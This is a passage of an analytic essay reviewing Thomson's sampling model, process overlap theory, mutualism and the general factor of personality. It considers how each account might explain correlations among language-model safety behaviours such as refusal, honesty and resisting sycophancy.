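McFarland (2012), in *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations*, dropped one of Thomson's less plausible assumptions, that a test either uses an element fully or doesn't use it at all. He gave ten tests random weights on eight independent abilities, so that every test depended on every ability to some extent. The weights had a standard deviation of 1, and he varied their average. An average of zero means that an ability lowers scores as often as it raises them. With a higher average, an ability mostly pushes scores in the same direction. He generated 100 correlation tables at each setting:

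| Average weight | Mean correlation | Lowest correlation (average over tables) | Tables with only one component above an eigenvalue of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.53 | 0 of 100 |
| 0.6 | 0.19 | −0.32 | 0 of 100 |
| 1.2 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 11 of 100 |
| 1.8 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 90 of 100 |

The analysis never recovered all eight abilities, and at the highest setting it usually found just one. A positive manifold, in which all the tests correlate positively, therefore depends on influences that affect the tests in the same direction. For instance, being easily distracted probably harms performance on almost any cognitive test.

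Safety tests don't have that consistency, since a readiness to refuse helps a model on HarmBench and hurts it on OR-Bench-Hard. Thomson's plain model can't produce the negative correlation between those two benchmarks, because the correlation it predicts, √(p_i p_j), is never negative. McFarland's version can, because it allows the same element to help on one test and hurt on another.

### Whether test scores can separate the two models

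In *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived Thomson's claim that the data never required Spearman's interpretation. They concluded that there is "no statistical means of distinguishing between the two" models (quoted in Kovacs and Conway, 2016, *Process Overlap Theory*). Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary later worked out how to fit Thomson's model to test scores. In *Measuring mental capacity*, they write that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

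The equivalence applies to the random version of Thomson's model. If two vocabulary tests use mostly the same elements, they will correlate more strongly than √(p_i p_j), and a single factor will no longer fit, as happens with real intelligence tests. Shalizi thinks the biggest problem with Thomson's model is that its simulated scores easily pass statistical tests for a single factor that real scores fail. But Spearman's original one-factor model fails for the same reason. Adding smaller factors beneath g can repair Spearman's model, and making the overlaps uneven can repair Thomson's.

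In his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests looking beyond correlations, at a graph with one axis for each test and a point for each person. If one factor determined everything except noise, the noise-free points would all lie on a line, whereas Thomson's model would let them spread out. Researchers could try this with language models, which can retake a test many times so that the noise averages out. But Spearman's model also includes a factor specific to each test. If that factor is a stable trait and not noise, repetition won't remove it, and the points may not lie on a line under either Spearman's model or Thomson's.

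### Process overlap theory

Thomson never said what his elements were, but Kovacs and Conway identify the most widely used ones in their process overlap theory. The theory draws on research into working memory, the system that keeps information in mind while a person uses it. Working-memory tasks require *executive processes*, such as keeping attention on a goal and shutting out distractions. In the theory, many kinds of test use these processes, while fewer use the specifically verbal or spatial ones. The tests correlate because they share executive processes, although no single process has to be involved in all of them.

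The theory also differs from Thomson's in how the parts combine. Thomson added them up, so strong spatial skill could make up for poor attention. In process overlap theory, a weak executive process acts as a bottleneck. If a person can hold their attention for only 40% of the items on a spatial test, and so gets the rest wrong, they can't score above 40% even with perfect spatial skill. The same limit applies to a verbal test that demands as much attention.

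This would explain why test scores correlate more strongly among people of lower ability. Weak attention holds back all their scores, while people with good attention are limited by more specific skills, which vary separately.

Kovacs and Conway also argue that a general factor found by comparing people need not be an ability that anyone uses. Someone may be better than most people at both vocabulary and mental rotation without using the same ability for both. They cite as evidence brain injuries that damage verbal skills but not spatial ones, and others that do the reverse.

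### Objections to the sampling account

In *A Gaggle of g's*, the fullest recent critique of Thomson, Tredoux (2025) objects, among other things, that nobody knows what a bond is. Thomson said it meant only "some very simple aspect of the causal background", which could be inherited or learned, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen considered the theory too vague to falsify directly. The vagueness didn't matter in 1916, when Thomson used his model as a counterexample, because a counterexample only has to be possible. But Thomson came to believe that his model was the more likely explanation, and to support that claim he needed bonds that could be identified independently of the test scores. Process overlap theory begins to identify them by proposing executive processes.

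Tredoux also finds random sampling implausible as an account of thinking. A test can't select elements, so the mind would have to select them, divide the problem among them and combine their partial answers. Elements coordinated in this way could hardly work independently. This is a good objection to treating the dice as a model of the mind, but a weaker one to the idea that tests overlap, because the dice formula holds however the overlaps arose. Randomness is needed only to make a single factor fit.

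Narrow tests pose another problem for the bonds theory. If a high loading means that a test uses many elements, simple tests should have low loadings, but Tredoux notes that vocabulary and Raven's matrices, a test of abstract patterns, both load heavily on g. Eysenck (1987) used evidence from reaction times and, by Tredoux's account, found the theory unlikely partly because of results from very simple tasks.

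A vocabulary score may plausibly reflect many abilities. Recognising a word is quick, but learning many words takes years of attending, remembering and guessing meanings from context. According to Kovacs and Conway, scores on tests like Raven's rose by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, while vocabulary scores rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century. They add that defenders of g can attribute these changes to specific abilities. It is harder to argue that reaction times reflect many abilities. Explaining a test's high g loading by the many elements it uses is also circular if the loading is the only evidence that it uses them.

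The most serious objection is Tredoux's argument that a bond able to contribute to any test is already a bit of general ability, and that Thomson therefore assumed what he was supposed to explain. The derivation partly supports Tredoux, since the factor does correspond to the total of the pool of bonds. Thomson himself wavered, writing in his obituary of Spearman that "Probably there is a general factor of intelligence", though he expected it to prove non-physical.

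But the two accounts still differ on what would happen if one part changed. On Spearman's account, raising g raises every score, whereas on Thomson's, strengthening one element raises only the scores on tests that use it. The same distinction applies to executive processes. If every test used the same one, it would be hard to deny that that process was g, but if there were several separate processes, they could be damaged or improved one at a time.

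The reply depends heavily on the elements being independent. Suppose two tests use 50 elements each and have none in common, but every pair of elements correlates at just 0.05. The two totals will then correlate at

50 × 0.05 / (1 + 49 × 0.05) = 0.72

A slight influence on every element can therefore produce a strong general factor without any overlap. Jensen saw g this way, as something like the speed of all mental operations rather than an ability. An influence that produced these correlations would account for 72% of the variance in each total. The actual candidates explain far less. Kovacs and Conway call the condition of the brain's white matter a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10% of the variance in the general factor. Elements could also become correlated if growth in one promoted growth in others, as in the mutualism account.

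### What the elements could be in a language model

Thomson and his successors were writing about people. To apply their account to language models, we would have to name some parts of safe behaviour that can vary separately. Plausible candidates include recognising that a request is harmful, keeping track of who has the authority to give instructions, resisting pressure over a long conversation, and judging how sure to be of an answer. Five behaviours might use them like this:

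| Behaviour | Harm | Authority | Pressure | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmful request made once | yes | | | |
| Refusing one after a long build-up | yes | | yes | |
| Refusing one that comes with a fake developer's order | yes | yes | | |
| Standing by a correct criticism when the user objects | | | yes | yes |
| Accepting shutdown from the right person | | yes | | |

The assignments are guesses, but they show how the account works. If the elements are independent and count equally, the behaviours in the first two rows correlate at 1 / √(1 × 2), or 0.71. Refusing after a build-up and standing by a criticism correlate at 0.50. Accepting shutdown and standing by a criticism don't correlate. No element contributes to more than three of the five behaviours, but the mean correlation is 0.31, and all five load positively on the first component, which accounts for at least 45%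 of the variance.

In this example, training a model to resist pressure should improve the second and fourth behaviours without changing the other three. Strengthening a common cause would instead improve all five in proportion to their loadings. More generally, the account predicts that behaviours that share more elements will correlate more strongly, and that repairing one element will improve only the behaviours that use it.

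To test the first prediction fairly, researchers would have to label the scenarios before looking at the correlations. They could record, for example, whether a scenario has several turns, a disputed instruction or a dangerous request. If scenarios with the same labels don't correlate more strongly than others, the proposed elements are wrong. If researchers chose the labels after seeing the correlations, they could explain any correlation by inventing an element for it.

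Such labels might also explain why prefill attacks are only loosely related to Petrova and Burden's general factor. Recovering from a reply that has begun badly may take a skill that few other scenarios require. Near-duplicate behaviours, such as deception and strategic deception, should correlate strongly because they share most of their elements.

Process overlap theory also suggests that safety scores should correlate more strongly among weaker models than among stronger ones. If some models lose track of long conversations, for example, that weakness could lower many of their scores at once. The weak correlations among OpenAI's recent models would fit this prediction, though they have other possible explanations.

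Independence is harder to defend for models than for people. A developer that works hard on recognising harmful requests probably also works on resisting pressure, so models that are good at one will tend to be good at the other. As in the example of the 50 elements, even a weak tendency could create a strong general factor. The factor's common cause would then be the developers' priorities and budgets. Two skills could be correlated across companies even if retraining one skill in any single model did not improve the other.

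## Can separate traits come to correlate by strengthening one another?

In the mutualism account, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as they develop, because growth in one helps the others grow. Better tests would therefore not remove the correlations. In Thomson's account, the correlations would disappear if psychologists could test each element separately, because the elements never affect each other.

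Van der Maas and colleagues borrowed this idea from ecology. If biologists surveyed some small lakes and found that every measure of a lake's condition, from water quality to the variety of its plants and animals, correlated positively with every other, factor analysis would yield a general factor for lakes. But the biologists wouldn't need to look for a single property that produces all the measurements, because they already know that the parts of an ecosystem affect one another. Van der Maas and colleagues think minds may develop similarly. For example, a good short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn help the child use short-term memory more efficiently.

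### The growth equation

Their model adapts the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for interacting populations. If x_i is a person's level of ability i, it grows at the rate

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i / K_i) + a_i x_i (Σ_j M_ij x_j) / K_i

where the sum runs over all the other abilities.

The first term describes how the ability would grow by itself. Growth is slow at first, speeds up, and stops when x_i reaches K_i, the *limiting resource*. Van der Maas and colleagues think of K_i mainly as a biological constraint, such as the speed or size of the brain systems involved. The growth rate a_i determines how steep the curve is.

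The second term adds the help the ability gets from the others. M_ij is the strength of ability j's effect on ability i, and these numbers together form the *interaction matrix* M. Growth rates and limits differ from person to person, but M is the same for everyone.

An ability stops growing when the two terms add up to zero. Dividing by a_i x_i and multiplying by K_i then gives

x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij x_j

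Each ability therefore settles at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute. For all the abilities at once, x = K + Mx, which rearranges to

x = (I − M)⁻¹ K

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Growth rates and starting levels have dropped out, so they affect how people get to their final scores but not the scores themselves.

Suppose there are only two abilities, with limits of 10 and 6, and each helps the other with a strength of 0.2. They settle at 11.67 and 8.33. In another person, whose limits are 12 and 6, they settle at 13.75 and 8.75, so the second ability is higher even though its limit is the same. Across many people with independent limits of equal variance, the two abilities would correlate at 0.38.

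With more abilities, one can also help another indirectly. As long as growth eventually stops, (I − M)⁻¹ equals I + M + M² + M³ and so on. M contains the direct help, M² contains the help that passes through one other ability, and higher powers contain the help that takes longer routes. If no interaction is negative, no entry in the sum is negative, so independent limits can't produce negative correlations.

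### A general factor without a general ability

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. When the limits were independent and the abilities did not interact, the final scores were almost uncorrelated. When the limits correlated at 0.5, as they might if g determined them all, the scores also correlated at about 0.5. In the third simulation, the limits were again independent, but every interaction had a strength of 0.05. The scores again correlated at about 0.5, all the abilities loaded highly on the first factor, and a one-factor model fit the data.

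Most of the correlation comes from indirect effects, in which one ability strengthens another by way of a third. Two abilities that help each other with a strength of 0.05 correlate at only 0.10 if there are no others, but the equilibrium formula gives 0.51 when 16 abilities all help one another at that strength.

Someone in the third simulation scores well overall because the weighted total of their limits is high. One high scorer may have exceptionally high limits for memory, another for language, and a third may just have no low limits. On the common-cause model, by contrast, people with equal general scores have the same amount of a single underlying trait.

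The interactions don't have to be equal. Van der Maas and colleagues drew them at random around an average of 0.05, and the positive manifold remained even when about a fifth of them were negative, though more factors were needed to describe the scores. They also divided the 16 abilities into four groups, with interactions of 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups. The equilibrium formula gives correlations of about 0.25 within groups and 0.13 between them. A model with four correlated factors and a general factor above them fits these data, much as in real intelligence tests.

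A high loading is harder to interpret if traits strengthen one another. In two simulations, the same ability had the highest loading, although it strongly influenced all the others in one and was strongly influenced by them in the other. Strategic deception has one of the highest loadings in Petrova and Burden's data, but if safety behaviours interact, we can't infer from this whether changing it would change the rest. The best place to intervene may also not be the original cause. Ecologists sometimes clear a murky lake by removing most of its fish, which in some cases works better than cutting back on fertiliser, the most likely cause.

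Heritability fits the account fairly well. Genes could affect each limit separately. Their influence would then increase with age, as twin studies find, because early scores depend mostly on starting levels and growth rates rather than on the limits. But tests with higher g loadings also tend to be more heritable. To reproduce this pattern, van der Maas and colleagues had to let the genetic parts of the limits correlate slightly, between 0.01 and 0.09. They acknowledge that correlated limits undermine the idea behind the model, although correlations this small are far too weak to amount to g.

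### Thirty-seven interacting behaviours

The same equations can be applied to a set of 37 traits, the number of behaviours in Petrova and Burden's benchmark. Let the limits be independent with equal variance, and let every interaction equal c. The equilibrium is then

x_i = (K_i + b ΣK) / (1 + c), where b = c / (1 − 36c)

Each trait reflects its own limit plus a share, b, of the total of all 37 limits. Any two traits have that total in common, and it also includes each one's own limit, so their correlation is

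r = (2b + 37b²) / (1 + 2b + 37b²)

| Interaction c | Correlation between any two traits | Average final level, as a multiple of the average limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 3.6 |
| 0.0235 | 0.54 | 6.5 |
| 0.025 | 0.74 | 10 |
| 0.027 | 0.97 | 36 |

An interaction strength, c, of 0.0235 reproduces the mean correlation of 0.54 that Petrova and Burden found. This small effect adds up because each trait gets help from 36 others. 36 × 0.0235 is 0.85, so 85% of the average trait's final level would come from the other traits. The system is stable only while 36c is below 1. Beyond that point, growth never stops, which the ecologist Robert May called an "orgy of mutual benefaction".

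The example is therefore fairly close to the limit, where small changes in c have a large effect on the correlation. Reducing c by 15%, from 0.0235 to 0.02, cuts the correlation by more than half. There is also no reason to think that a benchmark's list of behaviours includes everything that interacts. With 370 traits instead of 37, a correlation of 0.54 would require the others to supply about 95% of each trait's level, because independent limits average out more as their number grows. Equal interactions and independent limits can therefore produce a correlation of 0.54, but only within a narrow range of values.

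This version also predicts that, at c = 0.0235, raising one trait's limit by one point would raise that trait by 1.13 points and each of the others by 0.15. Retraining one behaviour should therefore improve each of the others by about 13% as much. Raising a score without changing its limit would have no lasting effect if growth continued, because the system would return to the same equilibrium.

### Does skill in one area predict growth in another?

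Correlations from a single round of testing can't show whether abilities help each other grow. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, therefore followed people over time. They gave tests of vocabulary and abstract reasoning to 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. They modelled each person's change in vocabulary as

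change in vocabulary = β × earlier vocabulary + γ × earlier reasoning

and did the same for reasoning with the two tests swapped. The mutualism account predicts that γ, the *coupling*, is positive in both directions. *Investment theory*, which holds that people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, predicts only the effect of reasoning on vocabulary. In the third model, both scores depended on g, and only g changed.

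The mutualism model fit best, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning than others who started with the same reasoning score, and better reasoners likewise gained more in vocabulary.

Kievit and colleagues predicted that coupling would be stronger in younger people, whose abilities are changing faster. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, tested this on 227 children at about ages six, seven and eight. The values below are standardised, so 0.2 means that children who score one standard deviation higher on one test gain, on average, 0.2 standard deviations more on the other.

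| Sample | Effect of reasoning on vocabulary gains | Effect of vocabulary on reasoning gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 14 to 25 | 0.155 | 0.203 |
| Ages 6 to 7 | 0.218 | 0.329 |
| Ages 7 to 8 | 0.276 | 0.449 |

All four values for the children are higher, as predicted, although the differences in the first column are too small to rule out chance. The mutualism model again fit best. To check whether their method was biased towards the mutualism model, the researchers simulated 1,000 datasets in which g drove the changes, and the comparison correctly selected the g model in 999 of them. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* reports similar coupling, between 0.13 and 0.28, in a sample followed from age 7 to 13 that includes children with language disorders.

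But coupling can also arise without any interaction. Suppose two abilities are stable and correlated, but test scores vary from day to day. Among people with the same reasoning score, those with larger vocabularies are more likely to have had a bad day on the reasoning test, so they tend to improve more at the next session. If the two tests correlate at 0.4 and each has a retest correlation of 0.8, this effect alone produces a coupling of about 0.15, which is close to the values for adolescents.

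The 2019 study is less vulnerable to this problem. Kievit and colleagues corrected for unreliability within a test session, which made almost no difference, though this correction doesn't account for children having good and bad days. More usefully, they fitted a model that separates lasting differences between children from changes around each child's usual level, and still found positive coupling in both directions. The larger effects in young children are also harder to explain by noise alone.

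Even so, both studies used only two tests, and neither tested experimentally whether changing one ability changes the other. Children's gains in vocabulary and reasoning also correlated (0.30) after the model accounted for coupling, so something else probably drove growth in both. The studies make it plausible that some abilities help each other, but don't show that this produces most of the positive manifold.

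### Does g strengthen with age?

If correlations build up during development, g should be weaker in young children than in older ones. Gignac tested this in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013), using data on 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The share of variance in total scores due to the general factor rose slightly until about age ten, but much or all of that rise seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests at each age. He concluded that the data did not confirm the mutualism account, though he noted important limitations.

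In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues had already simulated how g changes during development. With interactions of 0.05, g strengthened during most of development and then weakened. When they raised the interactions to 0.065, g reached its full strength before average ability began its main rise. With these stronger interactions, a three-year-old might already show a stable g, which would be consistent with Gignac's data.

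However, in this simple form, the second version avoids Gignac's objection only by predicting correlations that are much too strong. With 16 abilities, 15 × 0.065 is 0.975, very close to the limit for stability, and the equilibrium formula gives final correlations of 0.99. Measurement error would lower the observed correlations, but with reliable tests they would still be around 0.9, far above those found among varied intelligence tests. Unequal interactions or partly correlated limits might solve this, but someone would have to show that they do.

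A g that strengthened with age would not be strong evidence that traits strengthen one another, either. In van der Maas and colleagues' simulation of a common cause, g also grew stronger during development, because differences in starting levels and growth rates at first hid the correlation between the limits on each ability's growth. Studies of infants have found weaker correlations between subtests than studies of older children, which fits both explanations.

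Gignac also objected that mutual help would be very unlikely to produce exactly the correlations that a single factor implies. Some abilities should help each other more than others do, which would leave extra positive correlations after subtracting the factor. He looked for these in several datasets and didn't find them. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, reply that his premise is wrong. If all the interactions are equal, for example, the model implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings.

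That shows a perfect match is possible, but Gignac's point was that it is unlikely. Spearman's school subjects illustrate how orderly the interactions would have to be. *Extending psychometric network analysis*, by Kan, van der Maas and Levine, derives a set of interactions that gives the same correlations as Spearman's one-factor model. Classics and French help each other most, at 0.28, while pitch discrimination and music help each other least, at 0.07. The figure for pitch discrimination and classics is 0.14, but it is hard to believe that Latin and Greek help a boy's pitch discrimination twice as much as music does. Spearman tested only 22 boys, so the odd correlations in his table may be partly chance, but the example shows that a set of interactions can fit a table perfectly and still make little psychological sense.

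### Networks against factors

Kan and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model on modern test data. Their *network models* contain no factors, and link two tests if they still correlate after accounting for all the other tests in the set. The analysis removes links that may be due to chance. They compared the models using measures including the BIC, which rewards fit and penalises complexity (lower is better).

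The largest difference was in the scores of 1,800 people on the 15 subtests of a Wechsler adult intelligence scale. The network had a BIC of 610 and an RMSEA of 0.02, compared with 1,177 and 0.07 for a model with four group factors beneath g.

The second dataset, nine tests taken by 301 schoolchildren, gave a closer result. Kan and colleagues built a network from half of the children and tested it on the other half. On the first half, the BIC was almost tied, at 3,913 for the network and 3,912 for the g model. On the second half, the network did better, at 3,817 to 3,835, which is stronger evidence because the researchers had fixed the network's links in advance. The third dataset came from 3,779 adults who took seven tests by telephone. The network did better there too, but it was compared with a model that had two correlated factors and no g, so the comparison didn't test g.

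Networks may outperform g models because they are more flexible. On the Wechsler data, the search selected the network's links using the observed correlations, whereas the g model had a fixed structure. Kan and colleagues checked for this problem by simulating data from their g model. The BIC favored that model 99.8% of the time and never favored a network. This is reassuring if the g model is exactly right. But if g exists and a few pairs of subtests also share something small that the model omits, a network could represent those pairs with extra links and outperform the g model even though g was real. The simulations didn't include that case. The researchers also left bifactor models out of the comparison because they considered them unsatisfactory as explanations, although these models, which let g affect each subtest directly, often fit better.

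A link in these networks also has no direction and doesn't show that either ability influenced the other. Kan and colleagues take their results as evidence against g and in favour of mutualism, but they acknowledge that data from a single point in time can't show how individuals develop, and that shared influences such as genes remain possible. Their results are stronger evidence against one particular g model than for mutualism.

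Each account could also be partly true. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) propose a combined model in which abilities strengthen one another, tests draw on overlapping abilities, and some abilities are more central than others. Working memory might be so central that its correlation with g is close to 1.

### What would mutual strengthening be in a language model?

All this work concerns people, so applying it to language models is conjecture. In the growth equation, x_i could stand for how reliably a model shows a behaviour, K_i for the level that training on that behaviour alone would reach, and M_ij for how much another behaviour raises that level.

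Honesty training could make sycophancy harder, because flattering a user about a bad business plan usually involves saying something false. Training a model to stand by unwelcome criticism might in turn make it more honest in other situations. But if sycophancy is just one form of dishonesty, the tests for the two overlap, as in the sampling account, and neither trait has strengthened the other. Timing could help distinguish these cases. If the tests only overlap, honesty training should reduce sycophancy straight away. If honesty helps a model learn to resist sycophancy, later training against sycophancy should also achieve more than it would have without the honesty training.

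A shared self-description might also link the behaviours. Suppose a developer trains a model to describe itself as honest and willing to accept correction. Each behaviour that fits the description might reinforce it, and the description might then influence other behaviours. If 37 behaviours had no direct effect on each other but each had a two-way link of 0.147 with such a description, they would correlate at 0.54 (assuming the description has an independent limit with the same variance as theirs). If the description influenced the behaviours but they did not influence it, the description would be a common cause and the behaviours would not be strengthening one another.

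Some safety behaviours may also weaken each other. In the eight-benchmark study, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones correlated at about −0.7. Under the growth equation, two traits that weaken each other with a strength of −0.4 would correlate at −0.69, so mutual weakening could produce this result, although a single tendency to refuse explains it more simply.

The mutualism account is interesting because it assumes that the limits are independent, so any correlation has to come from the interactions. That assumption is less plausible for language models than for children, because a model's developer largely decides how far each behaviour will develop and trains many behaviours at once. The developer's overall effort on safety could make the limits correlate, just as it could with Thomson's elements, and the scores would then rise together without any interaction.

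The two mechanisms can also amplify each other. With 37 behaviours, interactions of 0.02 produce a correlation of 0.25 if the limits are independent. If the limits correlate at 0.05, because of shared budgets or priorities, the same interactions produce a correlation of 0.51. This mixture seems more plausible than mutual strengthening alone, because the interactions don't have to be as close to the level that causes runaway growth.

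Researchers could use Kievit and colleagues' method on copies of a model saved at different points in training, to test whether high scores on one behaviour predict later gains in another. Even a clear result could be misleading, because a developer who always trained for honesty first and against sycophancy second would create that pattern without any interaction between the two. To rule this out, researchers would need to deliberately change one behaviour in some training runs and leave the rest of the training alone.

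Jagadeesh and colleagues came close to showing that traits can strengthen one another when they trained an OpenAI model on health conversations. The improvements outside health fit the idea that good behaviour in one area helps it to develop in others, but the training could also have changed something that all the evaluations share. The experiment tested only one direction, so to show that the strengthening was mutual, someone would have to train the model on the other behaviours and find that its conduct in health conversations improved.

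## Is the general factor of personality a trait or a way of answering?

Thomson's overlapping elements and the mutualism account both explain correlations that really exist between people's abilities. Personality researchers can't assume that their correlations reflect real relationships between traits. Wanting to look good isn't enough to do well on a mathematics test, but anyone can tick "strongly agree" next to "I finish what I start". When personality scores all correlate in the flattering direction, the cause may be a trait that some people have more of, or some people may simply describe themselves more generously than others do.

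### From five traits to one

Most research on the question uses the *Big Five*: openness (curiosity and interest in new ideas), conscientiousness (being organised and hard-working), extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). Psychologists long treated these traits as independent. Digman (1997) pointed out that they appeared independent because researchers usually chose methods of analysis that keep factors uncorrelated. When researchers simply add up people's answers for each trait, the totals correlate.

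High scores are desirable on four of the Big Five traits. Researchers reverse the scores on the fifth, neuroticism, and call it emotional stability. The correlations between the traits then tend to be positive, and a *general factor of personality* appears. *Comparing Job Applicants to Non-applicants Using an Item-level Bifactor Model* (Anglim, Morse and colleagues, 2017) cites a meta-analysis in which the correlations had an average size of 0.23. If all ten correlations were exactly 0.23, the first principal component would have an eigenvalue of 1 + 4 × 0.23 = 1.92 and explain 38% of the variance.

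Musek (2024) recalls that his 2007 study found a very strong first factor in three samples that each used a different questionnaire. J. Philippe Rushton and Paul Irwing then reported similar factors in many existing datasets. Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu (2021), in *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?*, say the factor typically explains 20% to 60% of the variance in the underlying traits. If that range refers to a first component, 20% is little evidence of a general factor, because the first component of five unrelated traits would also explain 20%.

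Reversing scores can create a general factor, as it did with OR-Bench-Hard. In *A methodological critique of claims for a general factor of personality*, Revelle and Wilt (2010) simulated 24 questionnaire items spread evenly around a circle, each with an exact opposite. These items had two dimensions and no general factor. They then reversed the 12 items on one side, which put all 24 in the same half of the circle, and a strong general factor appeared, even though items at the two ends of the half-circle would still correlate negatively.

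Defenders of the factor can reply that nobody chose the direction of the Big Five traits to make their correlations positive. If the ten correlations were small and had random signs, reversing traits could make all ten positive in only one case out of 64, so the pattern does need an explanation. But researchers score each trait so that higher is more desirable. Any factor they find will therefore also be a dimension of desirability, and a habit of giving desirable answers would produce the same pattern.

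### Social effectiveness

Van der Linden and colleagues think the factor reflects *social effectiveness*, which they consider virtually the same as emotional intelligence. They mean understanding emotions and social situations, and being able and motivated to act on that understanding. Someone with a lot of it would probably be calmer, more sociable, easier to get on with and less rigid, and other people would find them reliable. All five scores would therefore rise together, as the common-cause model requires.

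On this account, emotional intelligence regulates tendencies that people already have. Two people might be equally prone to anxiety, but the one who manages it better will score lower on neuroticism. The same skill would help with anger, impulsiveness and inactivity. Van der Linden and colleagues don't claim that one number describes a whole personality. They accept that some people are friendly but slightly lazy, and others sociable but emotionally unstable.

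Proponents of a general factor also argue that it simplifies explanations. The desirable end of each Big Five trait tends to go with better job performance, higher self-esteem and less burnout. If the five traits were independent, psychologists would need a separate explanation for each, whereas a general factor could account for most of the pattern. That is an advantage, but when the outcome is also self-reported, as self-esteem usually is, a shared bias in answering would explain the pattern just as simply.

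### Flattering answers

The bias explanation has two main versions. *Social desirability* is the tendency to describe oneself, or to act when observed, in ways that others approve of. *Halo* occurs when a rater's overall impression influences their ratings of separate qualities. People who think well of themselves, for example, may sincerely rate themselves as hard-working, calm and curious without considering each quality separately.

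Neither bias has to be large. If five traits were unrelated but halo accounted for 23% of the variance in each self-rating, every pair of self-ratings would correlate at 0.23.

Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues (2009) built a model with a separate halo factor for each rater. Schimmack summarises the evidence in *The Evaluative Factor in Self-Ratings of Personality Disorder* on his blog, Replication Index. The halo factor appears in self-ratings and in ratings by acquaintances, but the two don't agree on who has more of it. People with more halo in their self-ratings also overrate their own attractiveness and intelligence. They report higher well-being, but people who know them don't rate it any higher.

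Bäckström, Björklund and Larsson (2009) tried to remove the bias from questionnaire items by rewriting them in more neutral terms. For example, "I am careful in my work" might become "I check my work more than once", which still describes conscientious behaviour but sounds less like praise. Anglim and colleagues report that this reduced the average loading on the general factor from 0.56 to 0.09. If all the loadings were equal, the factor's share of the variance would have fallen from 31% to less than 1%.

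Van der Linden and colleagues reply that the factor shrank but never disappeared, and that neutral wording probably makes a questionnaire worse at predicting behaviour. They cite data in which extraversion correlated 0.15 with job performance, but −0.01 once the general factor was removed. This suggests that the general factor contains whatever made extraversion predict performance, but it doesn't show what that is, because removing the factor removes both social effectiveness and any bias mixed in with it.

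### Blended traits

Ashton, Lee and colleagues (2009) proposed that scores for broad traits correlate because the traits share some of the narrower traits, called facets, that make them up. Warmth towards strangers, for instance, seems to belong to both extraversion and agreeableness. A questionnaire that includes such facets will produce correlated scores for the broad traits even without bias or a general trait. If two scales each added up six unrelated facets and had one in common, Thomson's formula would give a correlation of 1/6, or 0.17.

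Van der Linden and colleagues object that a model with correlated facets removes the correlations without explaining them. They say the Big Five would probably disappear too if researchers first controlled for the correlations between items. This is a fair criticism of a model that lets facets correlate freely, but it is less convincing when a facet's content clearly belongs to two traits. Still, such blended facets don't by themselves explain why the correlations run in the desirable direction. Shyness might combine low extraversion with high neuroticism, but modesty could combine low extraversion with high agreeableness, which would make extraversion and agreeableness correlate negatively.

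### Is the factor strong enough to matter?

Revelle and Wilt mainly object that the personality factor isn't very general. They measure generality with *general factor saturation*, the share of variance in the total score that comes from the general factor and not from smaller factors or noise.

In a simple example, six tests with a mean correlation of 0.3 have a general factor saturation of 0.72 if every pair correlates at 0.3, but 0 if the tests form two unrelated groups of three. The first eigenvalue and Cronbach's alpha are the same in both cases.

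Revelle and Wilt then compared eight personality datasets with five sets of ability tests. These are the averages:

| | Personality | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| First component's share of variance | 42% | 44% |
| General factor's share of variance in the separate scores | 16% | 33% |
| General factor saturation of the total score | 0.38 | 0.73 |

The general factor of personality is much weaker than g. The two look about equally strong if you compare only their first components, but the other two rows show the difference.

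Part of the gap in saturation comes from the number of tests. The ability batteries had 9 to 24 tests, while a Big Five questionnaire has five scales. A factor that accounted for 16% of the variance in every score would have a saturation of at most 0.49 with five scores and 0.76 with 17. The middle row is a fairer comparison, and there the personality factor is about half as strong as g.

Some estimates of how much the general factor of personality explains are larger because of the variance chosen as the denominator. In data from 628,640 people who took an online questionnaire, Erdle, Irwing and colleagues (2010) found that the general factor explained 57% of the variance in two broader factors that stand between it and the Big Five, but only 15% of the variance in the questionnaire's scales.

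Revelle and Wilt (2012), in *On when a factor is a general factor*, suggest that a general factor should account for at least half the variance of a test. In simulations, they also found that common methods overestimate weak general factors, giving values roughly equal to those reported for personality. However, the 50% rule is only a convention, and a weak factor might still be a real trait.

### Asking someone else

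A single questionnaire can't separate a person's traits from their way of answering. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a solution, the *multi-trait, multi-method matrix* (described in Revelle, 2024, *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*). Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare the correlations within a method with those between methods. In personality research, the methods are often different raters, such as the person and a friend.

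Suppose people's self-ratings correlate at 0.50 with a friend's ratings of them on the same trait. In the first column below, the five traits are unrelated, but each rater's halo accounts for 25% of the variance in that rater's scores. In the second, there is no halo, and a real general factor accounts for 25% of the variance instead.

| Pair of ratings | Separate halos | Real general factor |
|---|---|---|
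| Same trait, two raters | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Different traits, one rater | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Different traits, two raters | 0 | 0.25 |

The two columns differ only in the last row. If calm people really tend to be more conscientious, someone who rates himself as calm should have friends who rate him as conscientious. If the correlation comes only from each rater's overall impression, it should vanish when the two ratings come from different people. Data with only one rater per person can't distinguish the two columns, however many traits or people are included.

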